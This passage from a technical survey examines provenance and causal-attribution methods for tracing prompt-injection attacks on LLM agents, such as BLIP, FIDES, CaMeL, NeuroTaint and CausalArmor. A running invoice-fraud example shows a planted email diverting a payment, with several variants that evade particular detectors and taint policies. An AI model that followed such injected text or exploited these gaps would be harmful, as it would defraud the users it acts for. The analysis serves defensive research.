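The alternatives were much less reliable. Retrieving the most relevant 10% of the text reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. Asking a model which sentences its answer came from did about as badly (last column of the table). The other two columns give test results on whether adding text undoes an answer.

| Model | Larger sets that gave the same answer | Questions with an unbroken chain to the full text | Answers reproduced from sentences that the model named |
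|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.7% | 97.7% | 59% to 71% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% | 65% to 79% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 88.0% | 96.7% | 37% to 68% |

The tests correspond to two definitions. A task is strongly monotonic if adding sentences to a verifiable provenance always produces another verifiable provenance. It is weakly monotonic if every verifiable provenance can be extended to the full text, one sentence at a time, without ever losing the answer.

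To test strong monotonicity, Lin and colleagues took one minimal provenance for each question, drew 100 random larger sets that contained it, and counted how many gave the same answer. They present the averages as the percentage of tasks that are strongly monotonic, but the averages don't measure that, because a task fails the definition if even one larger set gives a different answer. An average of 90% could mean that nine tasks in ten passed on every set, or that every task failed on a tenth of its sets.

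The test for weak monotonicity searched for an unbroken chain from one minimal provenance to the full text, stopping after 500 calls if it had not found one. The result is a percentage of tasks, but the definition covers every verifiable provenance, and the test covered only one per task.

The results suggest that extra text rarely changes a model's answer when the model is looking up facts in an ordinary document. They are weak evidence about agents under attack, because nobody had written the documents to change the model's answer, and all three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

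### A gap in the guarantee

BLIP returns a minimal provenance for any task if the model's answers are repeatable. It makes only limited deletions, so the result could still contain a much smaller sufficient set. Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 is meant to rule this out for nearly all tasks, but it is false as stated. Under the theorem, if a task is weakly monotonic, every minimal provenance is also strictly minimal.

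The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $P$ is minimal but contains a smaller verifiable provenance $P'$. According to the proof, weak monotonicity gives a chain of verifiable provenances from $P'$ to $P$, each one sentence longer than the last. The set just before $P$ in this chain is $P$ with one sentence deleted. It still gives the answer, so $P$ is not minimal. But the definition of weak monotonicity only provides a chain from $P'$ to the full text $T$, and that chain need not pass through $P$.

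A text of four sentences is enough for a counterexample. Let $T = \{a, b, c, d\}$, and suppose that the model gives the same answer from these sets and no others:

$$\{a\},\quad \{a,d\},\quad \{a,b,d\},\quad \{a,b,c\},\quad T.$$

This task is weakly monotonic because the chain $\{a\} \subset \{a,d\} \subset \{a,b,d\} \subset T$ connects the first three sets to $T$, and adding one sentence to $\{a,b,c\}$ gives $T$. The set $\{a,b,c\}$ is minimal because the model doesn't give the answer from $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ or $\{b,c\}$, but it isn't strictly minimal because it contains $\{a\}$.

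BLIP's one-at-a-time refinement can return this set. Starting from $T$, it deletes $d$, and then every attempt to delete $c$, $b$ or $a$ fails. The faster version happens to find a smaller set here, because after deleting $d$ it deletes $b$ and $c$ together, which leaves $\{a\}$.

The theorem does hold under strong monotonicity. If $P$ contains a smaller verifiable provenance $P'$, then some sentence of $P$ is not in $P'$. Deleting that sentence leaves a set that still contains $P'$, so under strong monotonicity the model still gives the answer, and $P$ was not minimal. The theorem would also hold if the definition of weak monotonicity provided a chain between any two verifiable provenances where one contains the other. The chain test measured neither condition, so its 97% to 99% figure doesn't show how often BLIP's results are strictly minimal.

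### What a sufficient set can leave out

Even a strictly minimal provenance may be a poor explanation. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The set {3} alone reproduces the answer, 3, but doesn't show that the model used the other four numbers. They therefore recommend BLIP mainly for questions that resemble positive queries or simple running totals, and advise against it for those involving arbitrary negation or aggregation.

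Coincidences can mislead in simple lookups too. In another of their examples, the question is when a paper was published, and BLIP finds the right year in the paper's list of references, where it is the publication date of a different paper. Only a human reader can tell that this passage doesn't support the answer. Similarly, if an agent correctly pays account 111, a search for sufficient text might return an outsider's email that repeats the number instead of the invoice's account line.

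If a model can answer a question from its training, the smallest sufficient text may be empty. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, could give the original value without any passages for 220 of 425 claims. But when they replaced that value in the passages with a false one, the model gave the false value in 191 of those 220 cases. Replacing a value can therefore reveal that a model is using a text it could have answered without, which removing text can't do. Lin and colleagues don't report how often their models gave the same answer from an empty text, although some of their questions were about Wikipedia articles, and models can often answer such questions from training.

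For an injection incident, the most serious gap is in the duplicate variant, where {U, I, E1} and {U, I, E2} are both strictly minimal but BLIP returns only one of them. If its ranking keeps all four sources, BLIP first drops E2, which comes last in the text, and then has to keep E1. An investigator relying on this result would delete E1 from the mailbox but leave E2, which is also malicious and would divert the next payment.

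BLIP can search for several minimal sets. Finding one costs about 1.3 times as much as the original question, and finding five costs about 1.8 times as much. The search repeatedly cuts the text in half and tests whether each half alone gives the answer. Suppose the duplicate variant consists of four blocks in the order U, I, E1, E2. The first cut separates the request and the invoice from the emails, and neither half leads to a payment to 999. BLIP then reduces the whole text to one minimal set and stops, without finding the other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss some minimal sets, but argue that one good piece of evidence is usually enough to check a correct answer. That is reasonable for the use they have in mind, a journalist checking a fact, but an investigator needs to find every malicious source.

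BLIP also misses the forged withdrawal, F. It returns U, I and E, which are enough for a payment to 999, but without F in the actual mailbox, the agent would have heeded the warning and paid 111. This could not happen with a positive query. If deleting a row from the full database removes a result, that row belongs to every witness, because a witness without it would still produce the result after all the other rows were added back. When adding text can undo a result, a source can be essential to what happened and still be absent from a strictly minimal set.

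BLIP has advantages over searching for copied values. In the two-part variant, the only minimal set is {U, I, E1, E2}, so BLIP finds the email that contains no number. In the steering variant, an investigator can set the equivalence test to compare only the tool's name. The minimal set is then the request, the invoice and the note that calls the payment urgent.

This approach also works when the answer is wrong. An investigator wants to know what led the model to the mistake, and a set of passages that reproduces it is a good place to start. Lin and colleagues regard provenance as inapplicable to wrong answers, because no text could lead a careful human reader to one.

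All this concerns a single call to a model. Lin and colleagues leave chains of calls, such as an agent makes, to future work.

### Letting a query compute the answer

Provenance can be exact again if the model doesn't produce the answer itself. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) uses a language model to turn documents into a graph of simple statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The model also quotes the words that support each statement, and an ordinary program finds their exact position in the document. The model then translates the user's question into SPARQL, a query language for such graphs, and a database runs the query to produce the answer.

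A query computes each answer, so the answer comes with a provenance polynomial of the kind Green and colleagues introduced. For a question about the nationality of a film's director, the polynomial is the product of two statements, one linking the film to the director and one giving the director's nationality. A user can trace each statement back to its source sentence. If the graph has no answer to the question, the system returns nothing rather than a guess from the model.

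El Amrani and Galárraga tried this on 400 questions that require combining several facts. The query returned an answer for 327 of them, and 311 had a complete trace from the answer to the text. The conditions were favourable because the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, and the model that built the graph and wrote the queries could see the expected answer. The figures therefore don't show how well the method would work on new questions.

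The traces accurately recorded what the queries had done, and in some cases they showed that a correct answer had a bad derivation. One question asked which country a film's director was from. The answer, India, was right, but it came from a sentence that described the film as Indian and did not mention the director. Another asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned the right year, 1986, from two statements that the text supported, but it never checked that this company had published the game. In a third case, the answer was missing because the model had given one person two identifiers and the query could not join the facts about him.

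*EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to checking claims. A language model might summarise 1,600 restaurant reviews and write that no reviewer mentions vegan options. In the Evergreen system, a model translates this claim into a query. When the query runs, a model labels individual reviews by whether they mention vegan options, and ordinary database operations do the counting and comparing.

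The logic of a claim determines which rows Evergreen cites. Evergreen uses Grädel and Tannen's paired labels to mark rows that do or don't meet a condition. If the claim is that some reviewers enjoyed the chicken salad, one such review is enough to prove it. If the claim is that at least five customers complained, Evergreen cites five complaints. To prove that exactly five complained, it has to cite every review, because the remaining reviews show that nobody else did. Evergreen can handle absence in this way because the table is a fixed list of rows.

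Evergreen normally stops as soon as it has settled a claim, so it gives one explanation rather than all of them. If asked whether any notice lists Acme's account as 999, it would cite either E1 or E2. The duplicate would again be missing, this time because Evergreen stops early to save money. A query that computed the full polynomial over the same labels would include both emails.

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims about reviews and customer-support conversations. With Claude Opus 4.6 labeling the rows, Evergreen detected unsupported claims with an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The best competing method, in which a model wrote and ran its own programs, scored 0.83. Of the labels that Evergreen cited as evidence, 94% were correct with Opus and 82% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three other models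 as the correct label, and a human check of 104 of these labels confirmed 98% of them.

The remaining errors came from the labelling. Lee and colleagues read every query the model wrote and found each one equivalent to a handwritten query. They credit the small, restricted query language for this. A few wrong labels matter little to a claim about most customers, but they can make an exact count or a close ranking wrong. Even the strongest model had difficulty with claims that depended on such counts and rankings.

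In the invoice case, a system of this kind would extract two statements about Acme's account, 111 from the invoice and 999 from the email, and a query would choose between them. The polynomial for the payment would show exactly which statements the query had used, but not whether the model had understood the email correctly. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proves that every fact derived by such rules is true if the original facts are true and the rules are valid. It also proposes that no model output should count as certified by itself, however confident the model is. But a system that admits the fraudulent email as a source can derive the payment to 999 without any error in logic.

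The polynomial also doesn't record why the model wrote one query rather than another. In GraphRAGProv, the model sees the graph when it writes the query, so a statement from a document could affect which query it writes without appearing in the polynomial. In the steering variant, the note about urgency could do this by leading the model to write a query that pays at once. The polynomial would still show exactly how the query produced the payment, but to find the note's influence on the choice of query, an investigator would again have to test the model from outside.

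## Execution graphs and labels that follow data through an agent

The software around the model can keep an exact record of the prompts it assembles, the tools it runs and their results. It can also label data, pass the labels on at every step and use them to stop a dangerous tool call. Neither technique can follow data through the model itself, so any such system needs a rule for how a model call affects the record or the labels.

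### The invoice case as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from W3C, the web's main standards body, provides a vocabulary for such records. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an email. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent, in this vocabulary, is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, such as a person, an organisation or a program. The main links record that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one entity derives from another.

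*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, tool executions, model invocations, prompts and responses to W3C PROV, a standard that predates large language models. Souza and colleagues demonstrate the extension on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one, and GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one error can spread through thousands of layers. Starting from a bad choice, a user can follow the graph back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, or forward to the layers it affected. Souza and colleagues show that such queries work, but don't measure how often they lead to the true cause of an error.

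In the copying variant of the invoice case, the graph would contain three model invocations:

- M1 uses a prompt containing the request, U, and generates a call to open the invoice. The tool returns I.
- M2 uses a prompt containing U and I, and generates a search of the mailbox. The tool returns the fraudulent email, E.
- M3 uses a prompt containing U, I and E, and generates a call to `transfer` with the amount 4,200 and the account 999. The tool makes the payment.

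The links from the payment lead back to M3, then to its prompt, and then to U, I and E. PROV-AGENT links an invocation to its prompt as a whole, so it would need an addition to support the last step. Like any list of what the agent had read, the graph rules out E as a source of the decision to search the mailbox, but it traces the tool, the amount and the account to the same sources. If the agent had ignored E and paid account 111, the links would have been identical.

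Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, try to make the links more specific. Their system gives the tool's name and each argument its own node, and an analyser infers which earlier prompts and tool results each new action depended on. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. Attacks succeeded only 3% of the time, and task completion fell by about 1%. The inferred links were therefore good enough to stop most attacks, but this doesn't show that each one was correct.

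### Influence and support

In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues sort the links in an execution graph into four families by the evidence that establishes them. The examples come from the copying variant.

| Family | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | M3 used a prompt containing E | Read the log |
| Content derivation | The 999 in the call is a copy of the 999 in E | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other |
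| Causal | The account argument depended on E | Usually, remove E and run the model again |
| Semantic support | I supports a payment to 111 and contradicts one to 999 | Read and compare the contents |

The source that influences an agent's action can differ from the source that supports it. If the agent pays account 111 after copying the number from an outsider's email, the email influenced the payment, but the invoice supports it. The invoice would support the payment even if the agent had never opened it, because support depends only on what the documents say.

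The survey also recommends marking each link with its origin. A link is "instrumented" if the software recorded it during the run, "inferred" if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it. AgentArmor's dependency links are inferred, although they appear in the same graph as instrumented ones. A model's written reason for its own choice is only declared. The order of events is not a link, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

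### How labels spread

A taint label marks data from a particular source, and the software copies the label to whatever it derives from that data. Information-flow control uses such labels to decide which actions to allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies this method to agents.

Their labels have an operation called join, written $\sqcup$, which gives the label for a combination of data. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, joining them gives untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who might have written the data, and the join is then the union of the lists:

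$$\{\text{user}\} \sqcup \{\text{Acme}\} \sqcup \{\text{outsider}\} = \{\text{user}, \text{Acme}, \text{outsider}\}.$$

A confidentiality label can list everyone allowed to read the data. The join of several labels is then the intersection of their lists, because only someone allowed to read all the inputs may read the result.

A model's response receives the join of the labels of everything in its prompt, because nobody can tell from the model's arithmetic which labels would be safe to leave out. In the invoice case, the amount 4,200 therefore carries the outsider's label, although the email did not affect it. The email stays in the context, so every later call carries the label too.

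A simple policy allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. This stops the payment to 999, but it also stops a correct payment to 111 once the agent has read any outsider's email.

Costa and colleagues mention a method for narrowing the labels, though FIDES does not use it. Like BLIP, the method searches for a smaller set of messages that produces a similar response. It then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only their labels, because the model did not read the other messages. The omitted messages may still have affected which ones the search selected.

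### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES keeps most untrusted text out of the prompt of the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call. When a tool returns data whose label would change the label of the prompt, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task requires reading the contents, a second model with no access to tools can read them, and FIDES stores its answer in another labelled variable.

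Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The second model can then return a single yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is only one bit. A policy may accept the answer because an attacker can't fit new instructions into one bit.

Suppose FIDES labels the invoice as trusted and the email as untrusted. The planner's context then includes account 111 but not the outsider's claim. But the planner might call the second model to find Acme's latest account number in the mailbox, and pass the result to `transfer` as a variable. The choice of tool is then trusted, but the account number is not. A policy has to check the arguments to stop the payment, because checking only the choice of tool would let it through.

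Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the performance lost to the policy, except in travel tasks, where the policy rarely blocks anything and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a later model from 2024, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. The policy causes other failures by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy is meant to prevent payments that depend on untrusted instructions.

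In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without a policy. With a policy, none succeeded against any of the designs. That count excludes some attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful, including ones that changed the text of a message but not the agent's sequence of steps. The policies tested also didn't require trusted arguments. The result is therefore strong evidence that policies prevent attackers from hijacking an agent, but much weaker evidence that they prevent a fraud that changes only an account number.

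CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further. A model writes a program for the user's task, and CaMeL applies information-flow control to that program. For the invoice case, the program might open the invoice and pay the listed amount to the listed account. An email that arrives later as data can't rewrite the program. The labels can also be precise because ordinary code, like a database query, combines data by known rules. They lose that precision wherever the program asks a model to interpret a document.

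A fixed plan can't handle a task whose next step depends on what a document says, unless the plan provides for each possibility in advance. Costa and colleagues tested a related design, a planner that can pass variables along but never read their contents. With a policy, it completed 35% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the group.

### Policies written over polynomials

Inside a database, policies can use the provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues, which are far more precise than labels on whole messages. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, lets an administrator state which stored rows may or must contribute to a result. A policy for the invoice case could be:

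```
SOURCE REQUIRED Invoices SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Invoices.account = Payments.account
ON FAIL KILL
```

Every row written to `Payments` must then derive from a row in `Invoices` with the same account number, or the database cancels the query. The earlier query that took account number 999 from a bank notice would fail, because the number on the invoice is 111.

The policies apply to the terms of the polynomial after it is multiplied out. A database may execute the same query in different ways, which can produce $t_1 s_1 + t_1 s_2$ or $t_1(s_1 + s_2)$. Without this step, a policy based on the number of labels would count four in the first and three in the second, so its result could depend on how the database optimized the query.

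Recording full polynomials can make queries thousands of times slower. Summers avoids this by rewriting each query so that the database computes only the quantities the policy needs, such as a count or a maximum, while computing the result. In tests on five database systems, this caused almost no slowdown on average.

The guarantee covers one query at a time, and only queries without negation or recursion. An agent can run one query to read the bank notices and then write a second query with 999 typed in as a constant. The second query's polynomial contains no row from the notices, because the number passed through the model. A policy that forbids notices from contributing to payments would not stop this payment. The policy above would still stop it, because that policy requires a link to the invoice instead of forbidding a link to the email. Summers leaves policies for an agent's whole run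 to future work.

### NeuroTaint

Labels that spread to everything are of little use to an investigator who wants to know which source mattered. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which looks for more specific links after the run is over. An operator lists the tools whose results an attacker might control and the tools that can do harm (sinks). NeuroTaint then looks for three kinds of flow between the two groups.

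In explicit content propagation, the source's content reaches the sink's arguments, possibly paraphrased. For example, a web page contains instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in polished language. In implicit control influence, the source changes what the agent does without supplying the content of the sink's arguments. For example, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its findings to an outside address instead of running code on them.

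The third kind is delayed reuse through memory. An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and puts it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint stores the taint label with the saved text and restores it when the agent retrieves the text. This restores the path, but NeuroTaint counts a detection only if it also finds the content in a later sink call or evidence that the content affected the call.

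To find content, NeuroTaint tries four tests in order, from the most exact to the most general:

1. It adds a unique random string to the source's text and looks for that string in the sink's arguments.
2. It finds the longest common subsequence of the two texts, meaning the longest series of elements that appears in both in the same order. It reports a match if this is at least 15% of the length of the shorter text.
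3. It compares the embeddings of the two texts, and reports a match if the similarity is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It repeats the comparison for small chunks of the source, so that a short injection doesn't disappear in a long page.

The 15% threshold risks false matches for short arguments. If the comparison is character by character, any source containing a single 9 would match the account number 999, because one matching character out of three is 33%.

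If none of the four tests finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a causal check. It replaces the suspect source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and evaluates whether the agent would still make the same call. If there are several sources, it replaces them one at a time.

The order of these steps creates gaps in the invoice case. In the two-part variant, the number in E2 matches the payment, so the causal check never runs and E1, which contains no number, may go undetected. In the steering variant, the causal check can find the note that calls the payment urgent. But if the operator has also listed the tool that opens invoices, the check doesn't run, because the amount and the account match the invoice. If two notes each called the payment urgent, the check would flag neither, because it replaces only one at a time.

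### What the TaintBench score measures

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct, giving it an F1 score of 0.928. The version of FIDES they used for comparison scored 0.522.

This comparison is weak evidence about FIDES. A detector that raised an alarm for every scenario would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667, well above the FIDES baseline's 0.522. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, but leaving those out raises its F1 only to about 0.58. It also missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows. Under the joining rule of Costa and colleagues, a model that has read a poisoned search result passes the untrusted label to every later call. The baseline instead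 looked for known paths between tools, so its misses are not evidence against that rule.

NeuroTaint's own score is well above 0.667, but its meaning depends on the labels. Cai and colleagues labelled each scenario by its design, counting it as positive if the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. Two of them reviewed all the templates and a selection of actual runs, but they did not remove the source in each scenario to measure its effect.

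The main results use GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models may refuse the attack before it reaches a sink. If so, no flow took place in many of the cases counted as misses, and NeuroTaint was right not to report one. These cases count as errors only because the labels are fixed.

In 14 of the 200 negative scenarios, the source shares a topic with the sink's content but did not contribute to it. These scenarios are the most like an investigator's choice between a real cause and a harmless email on the same subject. NeuroTaint raised false alarms on all 14 and on two of the other 186. Its settings also use a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies" instead of the usual 0.60. If those are the policies for the negative scenarios, the detector's settings depended on the right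 answer.

A more basic problem is that the causal check relies on a judge model's prediction about the agent, which can be produced without running the agent. The definition of implicit influence compares the actual run with one in which the source is neutral. But the published prompt only describes both contexts to the judge, which answers yes or no on whether the agent "would" still make the call and sets its own confidence score.

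One worked example says that NeuroTaint "re-queries the agent" after replacing an email, but the rest of the description suggests that the auditor predicts what the agent would do instead of running it again. The reported token use for the check covers the auditor's queries, which average 457 tokens each and so have little room for an agent's full history. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times with the same set-up and took a majority vote, which addresses random variation but doesn't test the effect of a source. The TaintBench results therefore show that NeuroTaint can often recognise a flow that someone designed, but not that the source changed what the agent did.

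### What a path can prove

*PROV-DM* gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. W3C therefore treats a chain of use and generation as necessary for derivation but not sufficient. Similarly, a path from E to the payment shows that E could have influenced the payment. Finding out whether it did takes an experiment, such as replaying the decision without E.

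A missing path is stronger evidence, but only if the record covers every channel. Suppose the agent ran a shell command in an earlier session that wrote "Acme: 999" to a text file. If the software logs the command but not the files it touches, a later payment will have a path to the text file but not to the email. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that keeps labels and source references on an agent's data and on messages between its processes. Zhang limits the guarantee to operations and information that pass through the runtime. A number the model learned in training has no path to any source in the context.

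Even a complete log of data flows can miss an effect if it records only what the agent changed. Costa and colleagues track explicit flows, in which data moves into a result, but don't track what someone could infer from which calls the agent made. Suppose an outsider's email persuades the agent not to pay Acme. The agent doesn't change the accounts, so the entry "unpaid" carries no label from the email that caused it.

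## Removing a source and replaying the decision

An investigator can test whether the outsider's email changed the payment by running the model again without the email and checking whether it still pays account 999. A target depends counterfactually on a source if removing the source would have changed the target or made it less probable.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claiming an agent acted because of something in its history requires evidence from removing that item and replaying the decision, or from an estimate that such replays have validated. Reading the finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause from something that happened to accompany the failure.

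### The leave-one-out score

The usual measure of dependence is the leave-one-out score. For a target $Y$, a context $C$ and a source $X$, it is

$$s(X) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X),$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the context without $X$. A positive score means that the source made the target more probable, and a negative score means that it made the target less probable. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold increase.

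The table gives invented probabilities for the copying variant of the invoice case. The model writes the tool's name first, then the amount, then the account, so each probability is conditional on the earlier parts of the call.

| Context | Tool: `transfer` | Amount: 4,200 | Account: 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without the request (U) | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Without the invoice (I) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
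| Without the email (E) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

For the account, E scores $\log(0.90/0.001) = 6.8$. The invoice (I) scores −0.05 because it contains a competing number. The request (U) scores only 0.02 because the calculation assumes there will be a payment. For the choice of tool, U scores 3.0, I scores 2.3 and E scores 0.

The probability of the whole call is the product of the three columns, so the scores add. In total, U scores 3.0, while I and E both score 6.8. An investigator who scored the call as a single target would therefore give the genuine invoice the same score as the fraudulent email.

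The score also finds sources that influence the decision without supplying any text for it. In the steering variant, suppose the agent picks `transfer_now` with probability 0.90 when it has read the note about urgency and 0.05 when it hasn't. The note then scores 2.9, although a search for copied values would miss it.

Scoring $n$ sources takes $n + 1$ passes through the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds this up by reusing computation for the text before the removed source, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family. Combining these methods made scoring up to 300 times faster.

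### Choices that change the answer

Deleting text from the context can make a model behave oddly, so it may be better to replace the text with something neutral. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) tests for injections by removing the user's request and checking whether the agent still makes the same tool call. If it does, the instruction probably came from the documents. When the request was deleted outright, the model could treat the remaining tool results as examples to imitate and make arbitrary calls, so *MELON* replaces the request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. This test would probably miss the copying variant, because the outsider's email doesn't ask for a payment and, without the user's request, nothing prompts the agent to call `transfer`.

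The text that replaces a source can also affect the agent's decision. If the email is replaced with "No relevant information found", for example, the agent may search again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest using filler of the same length as one control. They also describe keeping the text but changing who appears to have written it, and cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared in a user message, tool result or memory entry than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

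Different replacements therefore test different things about E. Replacing the email with filler tests whether it affected the decision at all. Changing 999 to 888 tests whether the agent took its number from that email, and changing the sender tests whether the agent relied on who wrote it.

A replay can keep the recorded steps up to the payment or let the agent choose its steps again. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps them and edits only the model's input at one decision, because a full rerun takes more compute and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

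*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) simulates a chain of four steps in which one step retrieves a decisive value, a later step acts on it, and the other two have no effect. Redrawing the first step, which has no effect, changes the expected outcome by exactly as much as redrawing the retrieval step, because the agent redraws everything afterwards in both cases. Reusing the original random numbers for the later steps gives the two steps with no effect a score of exactly zero. But the retrieval step also scores zero in about one run in ten, when its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancel, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

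*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses the same problem by looking for the step where the outcome became fixed, meaning the last step at which redrawing the agent's choice still changes the outcome by more than chance. In Mahale's chain, this rule always picks the step that carried out the action. Mahale's method, which uses shared random numbers to find the step that made the difference, picks the retrieval in 52 of 60 runs.

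**Whether to keep the model's later reasoning.** If the agent wrote "Acme's new account is 999" after reading E, deleting E leaves the number in the context. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a banking task. An agent read a landlord's notice containing an injected demand for a transfer. A filter removed the demand, but the agent still made the transfer because its reasoning treated the demand as genuine. A replay that kept this reasoning would have shown little or no dependence on the notice. Masking the reasoning avoids this problem, but also removes anything the agent had worked out from other sources. Running both versions shows how much of E's effect passed through the agent's reasoning.

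This may partly explain why leave-one-out scores work worse for distant causes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, applied them to 531 recorded runs that ended in an unsafe action. The score ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of cases when that cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when other steps came between them. The labels came from a language model with human review, so some mismatches may be labelling errors. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring a diagnosis on the outcome of a replay instead of against a label.

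**How many times to run it.** Even with E present, the agent in the copying variant pays an account other than 999 in 10% of runs, so one replay that pays 111 is weak evidence that deleting E changed the decision. If deleting E made no difference, the probability that ten independent replays would all avoid 999 is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion.

The investigator should also replay the unaltered context and compare the result with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one several times, with a fixed policy in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when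 a tool failed, and restoring that position removed every difference.

When checking whether the replay produced the same call, an exact match is too strict for the wording of an email but right for an account number. MELON compares embeddings of whole tool calls, so two transfers that differ only in three digits may have almost identical embeddings. For the invoice case, comparing the tool and each argument separately is safer.

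### CausalArmor: comparing the user with each source

Kim and colleagues use leave-one-out scores to stop injections while an agent is running. When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending money, CausalArmor scores the user's request and each untrusted tool result. It divides each score by the number of tokens in the agent's output, and flags a source $S$ if

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau,$$

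where $\bar{\Delta}_S$ and $\bar{\Delta}_U$ are the resulting scores for the source and the request. With the default margin, $\tau = 0$, this flags any source that scores higher than the request. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged source, CausalArmor masks the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses again.

Commercial services usually don't provide the probabilities that the score requires, so CausalArmor calculates them with a proxy, the small open model Gemma 3 12B. In the copying variant, the proxy would process the full context and three shorter ones, which omit U, I and E respectively. Batching them saves time, but the number of tokens still grows with the number of sources.

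The table shows results on AgentDojo for the benchmark's standard attack.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed with no attack, before and after | Time with no attack, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3%, 0.0% | 89.4%, 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.22 |

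On 115 retail tasks from a second benchmark, DoomArena, CausalArmor reduced successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

These are good results for a defence, but a flag doesn't establish which source caused the decision. With the invented probabilities above, CausalArmor would flag both the email and the genuine invoice, since each scores 6.8 against 3.0 for the request. It could flag the invoice even for a correct payment, because the amount and the account both come from it. Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually scores highest when there is no attack, so such flags may be uncommon. A false flag also does little harm if the cleaning step preserves the invoice's figures, but it would point an investigator to the wrong document.

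CausalArmor also leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in context while scoring sources, and masks it only after flagging one. If that reasoning repeats a source's content, the score can understate the source's effect.

### AttriGuard: weakening the sources

He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to work without access to a model's probabilities. They define the "control effect" of the agent's observations on a tool call $c$ as

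$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

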